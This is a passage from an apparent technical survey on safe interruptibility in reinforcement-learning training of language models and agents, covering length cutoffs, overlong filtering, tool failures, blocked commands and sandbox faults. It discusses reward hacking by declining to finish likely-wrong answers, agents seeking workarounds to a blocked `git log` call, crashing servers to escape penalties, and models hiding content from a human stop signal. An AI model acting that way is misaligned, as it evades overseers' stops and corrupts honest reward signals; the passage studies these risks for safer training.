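Compact states would also make the conditions of the interruptibility theorems far more realistic. The lock has 10 positions and 2 actions, so a Q-table needs 20 entries, and an agent can visit each of them thousands of times. If the state were the full history instead, the first ten choices alone could involve 1,023 different states. Wrong choices lead back to the start, so an agent can reach every position before the goal from every other without starting a new episode. A tabular Q-learning agent could therefore meet the conditions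 on reachability and repeated visits in practice, whereas no model can when its state is the text so far.

Better states don't change the update, though. Yuan and Xie trained their puzzle models with GRPO and a single reward for solving the puzzle. If someone ended some of those games early with no reward, the moves that led up to the stop would be penalized, just as "Let" is.

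## Length cutoffs and automatic halts

Training software sets a maximum length for answers because a model stuck in a loop might otherwise write forever. When an answer reaches the limit, the software stops generation and passes the unfinished text to the checking program. A solution to a maths problem usually states its result in the last line, so the program finds no result and returns 0, even if the model would have reached the right number two lines later.

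Cutoffs can affect a large share of the answers in a training run. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At the start, roughly 40 per cent of the model's answers exceeded the limit.

### Three descriptions of one cutoff

We can describe the cutoff as an override, and so as an interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. After L tokens, the start rule I goes from 0 to 1, and a substitute policy picks the end-of-answer token in place of whatever the model would have written next.

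The limit can also be treated as the end of the episode, as Yang and colleagues do. The model chose every token in the text, including the last one, and no other policy acts, so there is no interruption.

A third possibility is to put the limit into the reward. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, use a limit to shorten a model's reasoning, and their rule amounts to

R(x, y; L) = 1 if the first L tokens of y contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise.

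The model could then keep writing indefinitely, but nothing after token L would count toward the reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward function is correct, so on this description an algorithm has no bias to remove.

| The cutoff is | Does another policy choose an action? | Can the bandit framing express it? | What should the model learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a forced end token | yes | no | nothing |
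| the end of the episode | no | only as part of the reward | to use the available length well |
| a scoring rule | no | yes | to finish in time |

Researchers switch freely between these descriptions. Yang and colleagues' survey lists one well-known length penalty under both reward shaping and episode termination. GRPO makes the same update in all three cases, as long as the trainer masks the forced token. The description matters when we judge the result, because it determines whether a model that learns to finish sooner has learned its task or learned to avoid an interruption.

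### A button that never fails

Even if we call the cutoff an override, the theorem about Q-learning doesn't cover it, because this override never fails. In the short-or-long example, θ could be 1 because the start rule exempted half of the long answers, but no answer continues past a length limit.

At the length limit, a token-level Q-learner would therefore execute only one action, stopping. Its values for all other tokens would stay where the programmer initially set them, because nothing in the training data could correct them. The learner would rate an unfinished 8,000-token answer as a certain failure if those values started at 0, and as a certain success if they started at 1.

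A trainer could deliberately let some answers, chosen at random, run past the limit. If 40 per cent of answers reach the limit and the software lets one in ten of those continue, only 4 answers in 100 need extra computation. The trainer would drop the answers that the software stopped and give each of the 4 a weight of 10 to make up for them. The update would then be correct on average for a model without the limit, though very noisy.

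Developers more often keep a hard limit but change its length during training. He et al. compared a run that had a 16K-token limit throughout to one that had an 8K limit for the first 540 steps and 16K afterwards. Both reached about 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, but the staged run took around 100 fewer hours to train over 1,000 steps.

The limit also resembles the nightly 2 a.m. shutdown that Orseau and Armstrong set aside for future work, because it always comes at the same point. Hou and colleagues even state the token limit in the prompt. A model that acted as if there were no cutoff would fail to finish any solution that needed more than L tokens, even if it could easily have written a shorter one.

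### Limits that belong to the task

Robotics researchers faced the same ambiguity earlier. Simulated robots usually train in episodes of fixed length, after which the software resets them. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for the limit. Sometimes the task itself has a time limit, and the agent should learn to do as well as it can in the time available. In other tasks the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience, and the agent should learn to act as if the episode could continue.

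Pardo and colleagues argue that if the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In their example, an agent can stay in place for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns a reward of 1, but each later step in the trap earns −1. The best plan is to jump at the last step, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than stay in place.

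The text so far shows a language model how many tokens it has written. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough to determine the time remaining if the limit never varies. If a trainer changes the limit between rounds, the model also needs the new limit, which Hou and colleagues put in the prompt.

If the time limit serves only training, the learner should bootstrap through it by setting the last step's learning target to r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ is the state the agent was in when time ran out. The target is just r when the task itself ends the episode.

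Pardo and colleagues tested both remedies on a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and an episode lasts at most three steps from a random starting cell. They trained three Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0.99:

| Agent | What it learned |
|---|---|
| Standard: treats time running out as a real ending and can't tell the time | heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time |
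| Time-aware: also knows how many steps remain | heads for the nearest goal if it can arrive, and otherwise stays put |
| Bootstrapping: continues the estimate past the limit | always heads for the goal worth 50 |

The standard agent ends up with a policy that suits neither purpose. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. For the cell before that, the standard agent bootstraps on two steps out of three and counts nothing further on the third, which gives

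⅔ × (−1 + 0.99 × 49) + ⅓ × (−1) ≈ 31.

With bootstrapping on every step, the value is −1 + 0.99 × 49 ≈ 47.5. The standard agent's figure averages the values from two different tasks.

The choice also affects how a simulated one-legged robot moves. When Pardo and colleagues told the robot how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. With bootstrapping, it learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of only 200.

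Pardo and colleagues say that bootstrapping suits any early ending that the environment didn't cause, which would include an operator's stop. Bootstrapping also lets PPO ignore interruptions without estimating a separate value for each action. The trainer discards the forced step and bootstraps from the critic's value for the state just before it.

This works only if the critic has a good estimate for that state. In the gridworld it does, because other episodes start in the cell where this one ran out of time. But when text has an 8K limit, no answer continues past its 8,000th token, so the critic has no outcomes to learn from when estimating the value of an answer cut off there. A trainer could provide some by saving unfinished answers and having the model continue a sample of them later.

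### What an unfinished answer counts for

GRPO has no critic, so it can't bootstrap. Trainers who consider a score of 0 unfair usually drop the unfinished answers from the update, which is called *overlong filtering*. Its effect depends on the baseline, as the short-or-long example shows.

Suppose that half of the long answers now run past a length limit, and that the model starts a long answer with probability q. As before, a finished long answer is always right, and a short answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Let a single parameter control q, so that the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − q for a long answer and −q for a short one. If the trainer drops the unfinished answers and uses no baseline, the average push towards the long answer is

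0.5q(1 − q) − 0.6(1 − q)q = −0.1q(1 − q).

Training moves the model towards the short answer, exactly as it would without filtering, because an answer with a reward of 0 adds nothing to the plain gradient.

Now let the trainer subtract the average reward of the answers that remain, b = (0.6 − 0.1q)/(1 − 0.5q). The push becomes

0.5q(1 − b)(1 − q) − (1 − q)(0.6 − b)q = (0.5b − 0.1)q(1 − q).

Since b is at least 0.6, this is always positive, and training moves the model towards the long answer.

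The sign changes because, with a baseline, an unfinished answer would have had a weight of 0 − b. Dropping it removes that penalty, which has the same effect as giving it a reward of exactly b. Filtering is thus a crude kind of bootstrapping, in which the average reward of the finished answers serves as the estimated value of every unfinished one. More generally, if the trainer credits an unfinished answer with v, the push is (0.5v − 0.1)q(1 − q). For q = 0.5:

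| Treatment of an unfinished answer | Credit v | Push towards the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Drop it, but count its 0 in the average | 0.55 | +0.044 |
| Drop it, and average only the finished answers | 0.73 | +0.067 |
| Bootstrap with the correct value | 1 | +0.100 |

The last figure is also the push that the model would get if there were no limit. Filtering recovers about two-thirds of it here.

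Filtering also gives the model an incentive to run past the limit when an attempt is going badly, because a finished wrong answer has a weight of −b and an unfinished one has a weight of 0. When the baseline is the average reward of the finished answers, the update follows the gradient of accuracy *among finished answers*, up to a positive factor. A model can raise that accuracy by solving more problems or by not finishing the attempts it would have got wrong.

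### What happened to the lengths

He and colleagues write the objective of a run with a limit as a product, for each prompt:

expected reward = (chance of finishing) × (accuracy when finished).

In their 8K run, overall accuracy rose during the first 100 steps, mainly because far fewer answers hit the length limit. Accuracy among finished answers fell sharply over the same period and started to climb only later. The early fall may be partly due to a change in which answers finished, if the model was now completing hasty attempts at problems on which it used to run out of room.

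He and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. They scored unfinished answers 0, dropped them from the update but still counted them in the average, or dropped them from both. Scoring them 0 made cutoffs steadily rarer. Dropping them from both raised accuracy among finished answers, but cutoffs became more common and overall accuracy fell. The researchers suspected reward hacking, which fits the loophole in the calculation. Dropping unfinished answers only from the update gave results between the other two, matching the order in the table above.

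He et al. tested the three models with a 32K limit, which rarely cuts an answer off. All three scored the same on AIME 2024, so filtering out cut-off answers in training had not improved accuracy. A model trained with zero reward for those answers used far fewer tokens. In one 8K run, the average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy. They decided not to filter.

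*VL Norm* (2025) describes a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on the number game Countdown. Filtering produced the longest answers of the methods compared, probably because overlong answers were no longer penalized. A penalty that grew with length produced the shortest answers, but neither method improved accuracy.

*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested popular training techniques on 8-billion-parameter models. Filtered models wrote longer answers than unfiltered ones with a 20K limit, as the calculation predicts, but shorter answers with an 8K limit.

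In this calculation, lengths can still fall under filtering. If finished long answers were right only half the time, the short answer would be the better choice and filtering would move the model towards it. But the model should move more slowly than it would without filtering, because crediting unfinished answers with b instead of 0 always favours the long answer. If Liu, Liu and colleagues mean that the filtered model wrote less than the unfiltered one at 8K, something outside this simple example must explain it.

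### Why filtering helps with tight limits

The calculation suggests that an unfinished answer should get credit equal to its chance of being correct if the model had been able to continue. When the limit is tight, many unfinished answers are sound solutions that need more tokens, so the average reward b is a better estimate of that chance than 0. But 0 is closer when the limit is generous, because most answers that still don't finish would probably be wrong even with more tokens.

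In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested filtering at four successive length limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths. At the start, about 30 per cent of answers exceeded 8K tokens.

| Limit during training | Effect of filtering on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8K | clear improvement |
| 16K | smaller improvement |
| 24K | about none |
| 32K | slight harm |

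At 32K, the filtered model scored 70.2 on AIME 2024 and the unfiltered one 71.4. On the newer version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the filtered model scored 45.1 and the unfiltered one 48.0. The AIME gap is small, given that Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of each such score at about 0.7. The unfiltered model also stayed ahead with 64K tokens at test time, although the filtered model might have been expected to benefit more from the higher limit.

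Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise, since penalties fall on many good answers at 8K and on fewer as the limit rises. Liu, Liu and colleagues also found a substantial benefit at 8K and very little at 20K. Among the overlong answers they examined, many at 20K were repetitive or showed no sign of ending, while more of those at 8K were cut off mid-reasoning. One would expect this if the right credit falls towards 0 as the limit rises.

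The 8K results still conflict. Liu, Yang and colleagues saw a benefit from filtering at 8K, but He and colleagues did not. The two teams started from different models and trained on different problems, and neither comparison shows which difference explains the conflict.

*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, helped make filtering popular. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024. Adding filtering raised the score to 36, a looser clipping rule raised it to 38, and a graded penalty raised it to 41. The developers added these one after another, so each gain depends on the changes already made.

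The graded penalty starts before the cutoff, at 16,384 tokens. It grows steadily from 0 to 1 over the next 4,096 tokens, and generation stops at 20,480. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, gets 0.5.

This makes the limit an explicit part of the reward. It also works rather like advance notice of a shutdown, since an answer that runs long loses a little reward before it loses all of it. Yang and colleagues (2026) describe other methods of this kind. LCPO puts a token budget in the prompt and trains the model to keep to it, while LEASH raises its penalty when answers are longer than a target and lowers it when they are shorter.

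### Brevity as a skill and as avoidance

Hou and colleagues used the cutoff to train three reasoning models to give shorter answers. They trained the models with GRPO, scored unfinished answers 0, and lowered the limit from 4K to 3K to 2K tokens over three rounds. After each round they kept the version with the shortest answers among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems had dropped by no more than a tenth. They then tested the models on four sets of maths problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

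| Model | Average length | Accuracy, all four sets | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8 → 57.4 | 29.4 → 27.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7 → 63.2 | 40.3 → 36.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6 → 82.4 | 78.8 → 72.5 |

Tightening the limit in rounds helped the first model. Going straight to a 2K limit gave an average length of 4,650 tokens, about 1,000 more than tightening it gradually, and slightly lower accuracy.

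The first model learned a more concise style, but the models didn't learn to stop at 2,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the first model still wrote 5,631 tokens on average, nearly three times its final training limit. In an example from Hou and colleagues, the original model used 453 tokens to understand the question, reached its 2,000-token thinking limit before it noticed a mistake, and answered wrongly. After training, the model used 166 tokens on that part and got the answer right. Training shortened the beginning of the answer, far from the limit, because GRPO penalizes every token of an unfinished answer equally.

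Whether this counts as avoiding an interruption depends on the purpose of the limit. If users will get answers from a model with a 2K limit, or pay for each token, the model should be brief, and one that ignored the limit would be worse. The cutoff is then like Langlois and Everitt's whisky, a real feature of the world that the agent should take into account.

If the limit exists only to save computing time during training, the adapted definition of safe interruptibility lets us test it by removing the limit and checking whether the model does worse than if it had been trained without one. By that standard, He and colleagues' 8K run did little damage. It roughly halved answer length, and accuracy at 32K stayed about the same. The first model in the table above lost nothing overall but dropped a couple of points on the hardest problems.

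QwQ-32B lost more than 6 points on AIME 2024. This is much closer to the example of the robot that stays indoors. The model had been solving some hard problems with long answers, the limit stopped those answers from earning reward, and the model kept writing shorter ones after the limit was removed. Hou and colleagues note that this model and DeepScaleR had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so they may have had less unnecessary text to cut. These comparisons are with the models before they were trained with the limit, and a model trained equally long without one might have improved.

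Raising the limit in a later stage can reverse the effect. In Liu, Yang and colleagues' run, the average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 during the 8K stage, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4 to 44.6. After the 16K stage, accuracy was 56.7. A model that skipped the 8K stage reached only 51.8, so training with the shorter limit first seems to have helped. Answers also grew longer again, and accuracy improved, as soon as He and colleagues raised their limit.

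Avoiding a length limit is also fairly harmless. The model in these experiments can't switch off or move the limit, so it can avoid a cutoff only by writing less. But the policy gradient treats a person's stop signal the same way. If the person stopped answers that contained a particular kind of content, the model might learn to leave that content out or to put it in a form the person doesn't recognise.

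### Halts that the text sets off

Software can also stop an answer because of what it contains, most obviously when the model repeats the same passage in a loop. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that as they trained instruction-tuned models, loops made up a growing share of the answers that exceeded the length limit, and that filtering kept this share low. They take this as a sign that penalties for unfinished answers weaken a model's ability to stop.

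Length penalties also shorten sound answers. Once those finish before the cutoff, loops will make up a larger share of the answers still cut off, even if there are no more loops than before. The share alone therefore doesn't establish that loops have become more common.

Suppose a program ends an answer once the same passage has appeared ten times in a row. Orseau and Armstrong's start rule takes the whole history as input, so it can set I to 1 when the text ends in ten copies of a passage and to 0 otherwise. The substitute policy again picks the end-of-answer token. As with other stops part-way through an answer, only the token-level framing can express when the program stopped it.

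Unlike a length limit, a repetition halt does not come at a fixed point. It may end one answer after 600 tokens and let another run for 30,000. The model therefore has no fixed length to adapt to, and an answer that keeps making progress will not trigger the halt, however long it is.

How much a halt distorts training depends on the reward it takes away. If a looping answer would have run to the length limit and scored 0, ending it early takes away no reward. Every policy then has the same expected reward with or without the halts, so the halts add no training signal, even with a plain policy gradient.

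False alarms reduce the average reward. A proof that checks many similar cases, or a long table of zeros, might set off the rule. If the program halts 10 answers in 100 and one would have been right, the average reward drops by 0.01. If a length limit ends 40 answers in 100 and half would have been right, it drops by 0.2.

A trainer can measure the false alarms by making the halt fail occasionally, which the theorems require anyway. With θ at 0.95, one in twenty looping answers continues, and the trainer can count how many of these recover. If loops are rare, this takes much less compute than letting answers run past a length limit.

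Halted loops should score 0, and the trainer shouldn't filter them out. Filtering would credit each loop with the average reward of the finished answers, even though its expected reward is close to zero.

If a loop really is hopeless, the halt can even pass El Mhamdi and colleagues' test for each update, because the tokens before the halt get the same penalty whether or not it takes effect. Standard GRPO breaks this equality by dividing by length, so a loop halted after 2,000 tokens gets four times the penalty per token of one that runs to 8,000.

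## Tool failures, timeouts and blocked calls

Many language models work as *agents*, using tools over several turns. The model writes a call, such as a command to run some tests, and stops. Software runs the command and adds the output to the context, and the model then writes its next call. When the model submits its work or reaches a limit, a program computes one reward, for instance 1 if the repaired code passes all its tests.

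A tool call can fail because the tool returns an error, a permission system refuses the call, time runs out, or the machine that hosts the tools crashes. Any of these can leave a run with a reward of 0, but the model should learn something different from each.

### Why a run of tool calls is not a bandit

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) contrasts maths problems, which a trainer can model as bandits, with software engineering, which it models as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, where the agent can't see the true state. For a coding agent, the state includes every file and running process on the machine, but the agent sees only what its commands print, so it has to choose each command from the history of earlier commands and outputs.

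A single answer can pass for one choice because nothing from outside enters the text while the model writes. Tool results do come from outside, and they can differ between runs of the same task. Suppose an agent has to book the cheaper of two flights, and the prices change from run to run. It can look up the prices and then book. Any two calls fixed in advance will book the cheaper flight only half the time, while an agent that reads the prices before booking always gets it right. One could call "look up the prices, then book the cheaper flight" a single arm, but a rule for choosing actions is a policy. (If the tool always gives the same output for the same call, as a Python interpreter usually does, a fixed list of calls can still be the best plan for a given task.)

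Golubev and colleagues treat each turn, made up of a command and any reasoning before it, as one action. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines turns and tokens in a two-level process. At the upper level, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's whole next turn, and the reward comes at the end. At the lower level, each token is an action with no reward of its own. The same network chooses actions at both levels, and the discount factor is 1 throughout.

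The software also enforces the boundary between turns. In SimpleTIR, it stops generation as soon as the model has written a complete block of code, which prevents the model from making up the code's output.

The extra structure doesn't change how GRPO assigns credit, which is still equal for every token the model wrote.

### Four kinds of failure

| Event | Who decides what is executed? | Interruption in the theorems' sense? | What should the agent learn? |
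|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns an error | the agent | no | to handle it |
| A permission system blocks or replaces the call | the permission system | yes, if the block doesn't depend on the call | depends on why the block exists |
| The run reaches a time or step limit | the software that ends the run | depends on the description, as with length cutoffs | to finish in time, if users will set the same limit |
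| The training system crashes | nobody | no | nothing |

An error message is an observation from the environment. The agent chose the call, the tool tried to carry it out, and no other policy acted. This is true even if the call didn't cause the error, as when a search engine is briefly down. Such outages will also happen after training, so the agent needs to know how to handle them.

A blocked call counts as an override if the action is the whole turn, because the agent chose one command and the system executed another, or none. It doesn't count as one in the token-level framing, where the model wrote every token it chose and the refusal is text it receives afterward. At the turn level, Orseau and Armstrong's start rule can describe an operator who cuts off all tools for a while. A system that refuses particular commands responds to the agent's choice, so describing it requires Langlois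 and Everitt's modified-action model.

Suppose an agent can answer a question from memory, which is right 60 per cent of the time, or query a database, which gives the right answer half the time and fails the other half. If the agent gets an error message when a query fails, it can still answer from memory, so querying earns an average reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8. That is more than the 0.6 from memory alone, so training favours querying. If each failure instead ends the run with a reward of 0, querying earns 0.5 on average and training favours memory. If the failures come from an overloaded training server that users will never encounter, querying would earn 1 in actual use, but scoring the crashed runs 0 will still teach the agent to avoid the database.

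### Training on tool errors

Most trainers show the model its errors and let it continue. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems using Python. After each call, the model receives the program's output, an error message, or a notice that the program exceeded its time limit. This kind of timeout is an observation like any other, because the model's run continues and it can write a faster program.

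Equal credit is a problem here because a right answer also reinforces any failed calls before it. With plain GRPO, the share of failed calls in correctly answered runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 10 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 15 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

Shang and colleagues therefore generate 32 runs per problem and train on 16. They keep a random half of the failed runs and half of the successful ones, favouring successes with few tool errors. A run with no tool calls is treated as if half its calls had failed, because otherwise the selection would favour runs that avoided the tool. With this method the error rate kept falling, and over 300 training steps the model scored higher on competition maths than under plain GRPO and gave shorter answers. Shang and colleagues had rejected an explicit penalty for errors because it might discourage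 exploration and lead to reward hacking. Their selection also favours runs with few errors, but only among those that reach the right answer.

*CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) edits the training record instead. When a call fails, the model receives the error and tries again. If a later attempt works, the software replaces the failed call with the working code, so the record shows the call succeeding on the first attempt. The software keeps the original reasoning if the two pieces of code are similar, and replaces it as well if they differ a lot. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 67.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 59.4 for the same model trained on unedited runs.

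The edited runs are not fair samples of the model's behaviour, because the model wrote the working code only after seeing the error, even though Xu and colleagues recompute the code's probability without the error in view. The method therefore partly trains the model to imitate its own corrections. It could also give the model too little practice at recovering from errors, so Xu and colleagues left 30 per cent of the runs unedited for a 7-billion-parameter model.

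*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), by contrast, trains on recovery more often. A second model writes a diagnosis of each failed call, and the agent then makes several new attempts from that point. In the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues keep badly formatted calls in the context but don't train the model to write them.

### Adding errors on purpose

Some researchers deliberately make tools fail during training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) added random tool failures while training a 3-billion-parameter model, then tested it with working tools. Test scores stayed fairly stable at failure rates up to 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, training became slower and less stable, and scores clearly dropped.

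In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) got better results by disturbing only some of the runs. In those runs, tools returned errors, cut-off output, false information or irrelevant detail. They started with no disturbances and added more whenever the success rate in disturbed runs came within 5 percentage points of the rate in clean ones. They disturbed at most half the runs for each task.

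They also compared disturbed runs only with one another when computing the advantages. If clean runs succeed 80 per cent of the time and disturbed runs 40 per cent, a successful disturbed run gets an advantage of +0.4 with a shared baseline of 0.6, and +0.6 with a separate baseline of 0.4. Because the trainer decides which runs to disturb before they begin, both methods give the same update on average, apart from the scaling by standard deviation, but separate baselines make the update less noisy.

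The table shows the percentage of simulated food-delivery tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model completed.

| Training | Test with disturbances | Test without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No disturbances | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Disturbances in every run | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Disturbances in some runs, increasing gradually | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Disturbing every run removed most of the benefit of training, even on the undisturbed test. This may help explain the drop at a 10 per cent failure rate in the other experiment. If each run made 20 calls, a 5 per cent failure rate would leave 36 per cent of runs without a failure, but a 10 per cent rate would leave only 12 per cent.

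An agent trained with unreliable tools can see when a tool has failed, so it can learn to respond to failures without avoiding tools in general, unlike the warehouse robot, which avoided going outside. On a set of retail tasks, the model from Chen and colleagues made fewer calls than the untrained one when tools were unreliable (11.4 per task instead of 13.9), but a similar number when tools were reliable (6.7 and 7.1).

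Xue and colleagues did see training push a model away from tools. Tool output often differs from the text a model learned from, and it made the model's writing in later turns increasingly erratic. When a run collapsed into nonsense, the good early turns got the same penalty as the bad final one, and the model drifted towards answering in a single turn. Masking the tool output didn't prevent this, because the problem was in the text the model wrote afterwards.

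Their remedy is to leave out any run with a "void turn", one that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 50.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 20.8 without the filter. Stopping runs at a void turn but still training on them gave only 26.1, so most of the gain came from leaving them out of the update. The model causes void turns itself, so it should arguably be penalized for them. The filter removes that penalty, but training still stayed stable.

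### One blocked call, two logs

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent trained partly on real bugs that programmers had already fixed. The commands `git log` and `git show` display a project's history, which may reveal the fix. When the agent tries either one, the software blocks the call and returns a message that the command is not allowed.

Suppose an agent can either open the faulty file, after which it repairs the bug 60 per cent of the time, or call `git log`. If the call works, the agent always repairs the bug. If the call is blocked, the agent loses a turn, then opens the file and repairs the bug only 50 per cent of the time. The table shows what turn-level Q-learning would learn from two kinds of logged data if one `git log` call in a hundred works.

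| What the log records | Value of `git log` | Value of opening the file | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git log`, followed by "denied" | 0.505 | 0.6 | opens the file |
| The system opens the file instead, and the log lists this as the agent's own action | 1 | 0.6 | keeps calling `git log` |

In the first log, the block counts as part of the environment, and the agent learns to avoid the blocked call. In the second, it counts as an override, so each replaced call updates the value of opening the file, and only the `git log` calls that got through update the value of `git log`. The same choice about what to record determined whether the gridworld agent drank the whisky.

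The first log seems better for a banned shortcut because the agent stops wasting turns on it, but it also gives the agent a reason to look for a way around the block. If the agent could find the fix by reading Git's files directly, doing so would have a value of 1, far more than any other available action. With the second log, `git log` already has a value of 1, so the agent would gain nothing from a workaround.

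Krasowski and colleagues list four other options for researchers who work on safe robots: learning from the chosen action, the executed action, the chosen action with a penalty, or both the executed action and the penalised chosen action.

GRPO, however, can use only the first of the two logs correctly. The refusal, like the filter that slows a robot down, depends on the agent's choice, so that choice has to stay in the update. The second log replaces it with a command the model didn't write, and GRPO would then train the model on that command. A trainer therefore can't get a GRPO agent to disregard a block by changing the log.

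### Runs that reach a limit

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter coding agent trained only by reinforcement learning. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 23 to 42 per cent. *DeepSWE* also introduces *compact filtering*, which extends overlong filtering to agents. This method leaves a run out of the update if it fills the context, passes a 20-minute timeout or uses up its allowed steps.

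A coding agent edits files as it goes, so its unfinished work may already pass every test, unlike a half-written maths answer. Compact filtering also discards these correct but unsubmitted repairs.

The developers do this on purpose, as part of their first reason for the filter. An agent may stumble on a correct repair without knowing it, then change files at random. If the run earned a reward, training would reinforce the random changes too. When only submitted work counts, the agent has a reason to test its repair until it is confident. In a comparison using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the developers found that the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

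Their second reason is that filtering discourages long deliberation within a step and encourages the agent to spread its reasoning over more steps. Their evidence is a training run in which responses got shorter while the number of steps grew. The filter was on throughout, so the run doesn't show that filtering caused the change.

Song and colleagues tried the same kind of masking with their own agent, and average reward fell steadily until training collapsed. They suggest that Together AI got a different result because it used easier problems and started from a model with no supervised training on such tasks, while their own agent had already trained on many long examples.

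Early in their training, about 20 per cent of runs reached a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting anything. They found that the code from 24.3 per cent of these runs solved the problem. The software now submits whatever the agent has produced when it reaches a limit, and a correct repair then earns 0.5 instead of 1, so an unfinished run would earn about 0.12 on average. Dropping a run through masking is like giving it the average reward, which was about 0.35 at the start of their training, so masking treated endless testing as better than it was.

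Golubev and colleagues similarly warn that discarding overlong runs removes the penalty for looping, since in their experience these runs often come from an agent stuck in a loop. They keep these runs and subtract a penalty that grows with the number of steps.

The forced submission fits Orseau and Armstrong's definition well, since another policy replaces the agent's choice with "submit" at the last step. Forcing a submission does much less damage than a cutoff with a reward of 0, because the agent still gets some credit for finished work. Song and colleagues also tell the agent after every turn how many steps remain, so it can plan for the limit. Pardo and colleagues recommend this when a time limit is part of the task.

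A limit in minutes is harder to plan for, because the text doesn't show elapsed time. The same commands may finish in time on one server and time out on another, so both the agent's choices and the hardware can contribute to a timeout.

### Faults in the training system

Faults in the hardware and software around an agent can affect a large share of its training runs. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of a coding agent's early runs. Roughly 16 per cent of them contained at least one failure caused by the *sandbox*, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. The developers had been adjusting the learning algorithm to fix problems caused by the environment.

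The usual remedy is to discard the affected runs. Song and colleagues do this when a sandbox fails to start. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes excluding runs with connection errors or failed start-ups from the baseline and the update. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes removing crashed runs before computing the average, because scoring them 0 would lower the baseline even if the trainer masked those runs afterwards.

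Removing crashed runs gives a fair sample only if the agent had nothing to do with the crashes. An agent might start so many processes that it brings the server down. If the software records this as a server fault, the run is removed and the agent avoids a penalty, which makes the group look better than it was. The software can also make the opposite mistake and score a server fault as the agent's failure. *Explore More, Drift Less* treats this as the more conservative mistake. But if the faults mostly affect one kind of action, as in the database example, the agent learns to avoid that action.

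*EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes a more detailed set of rules for a model that acts in a simulator by writing Python:

- If the code can't be parsed, the model gets up to two more attempts before the simulator runs anything.
- Errors that occur while the code is running stay in the record, because the model can learn from them.
- After four such errors the run ends, and a penalty for each error keeps this from being an attractive way out.
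- If a failed run has accumulated more than a million tokens of context, the trainer replaces it with a new one.

The last rule saves memory, but it discards extremely long runs only when they fail, so such runs look more successful than they are. This is the same bias as in the note on deleting interrupted histories, where the outcome also determined which episodes were kept.

Some faults don't cause a crash. In the KAT-Coder work, settings from the sandbox sometimes overrode those of the checking program, which then returned wrong verdicts. Golubev and colleagues updated their text-generation software and didn't notice at first that the new version excluded unlikely tokens. Test scores rose briefly, then fell after 5 to 10 rounds of training. The software was overriding the model's token choices without recording that it had done so, which made the probability ratios in the training update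 wrong. Performance recovered when they turned the exclusion off.

People who evaluate agents also have to separate the agent's failures from the system's. The research group Epoch AI reports results from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark by the company Datacurve that is unrelated to the agent of the same name. Runs that fill the context or time out count as failures, while errors by the model's provider or the infrastructure don't count. An agent trained with compact filtering would therefore fail a task if it ran out of time, although training never penalised it for doing so.

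## Text changed or continued by another hand part-way through an answer

When a tool fails or a permission system refuses a call, the message reaches the model between its turns. Software can also intervene within a turn, among the model's own tokens. It might end the model's reasoning early, forbid tokens that would break a file format, or replace a word the model has just written. Some training systems also let a newer version of the model finish an answer that an older version began.

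Many of these edits concern *reasoning models*, which write their reasoning, then a closing tag, then the answer the user sees.

### Forced, banned and replaced tokens

Suppose a program writes the closing tag as soon as the reasoning reaches 2,000 tokens. In Orseau and Armstrong's notation, I is 1 when the text contains 2,000 tokens of unclosed reasoning and 0 otherwise, and π_INT always picks the closing tag. The override depends only on the history, as the definition requires, and not on the token the model was about to write. The interruption lasts one step, after which the model regains control and writes its answer.

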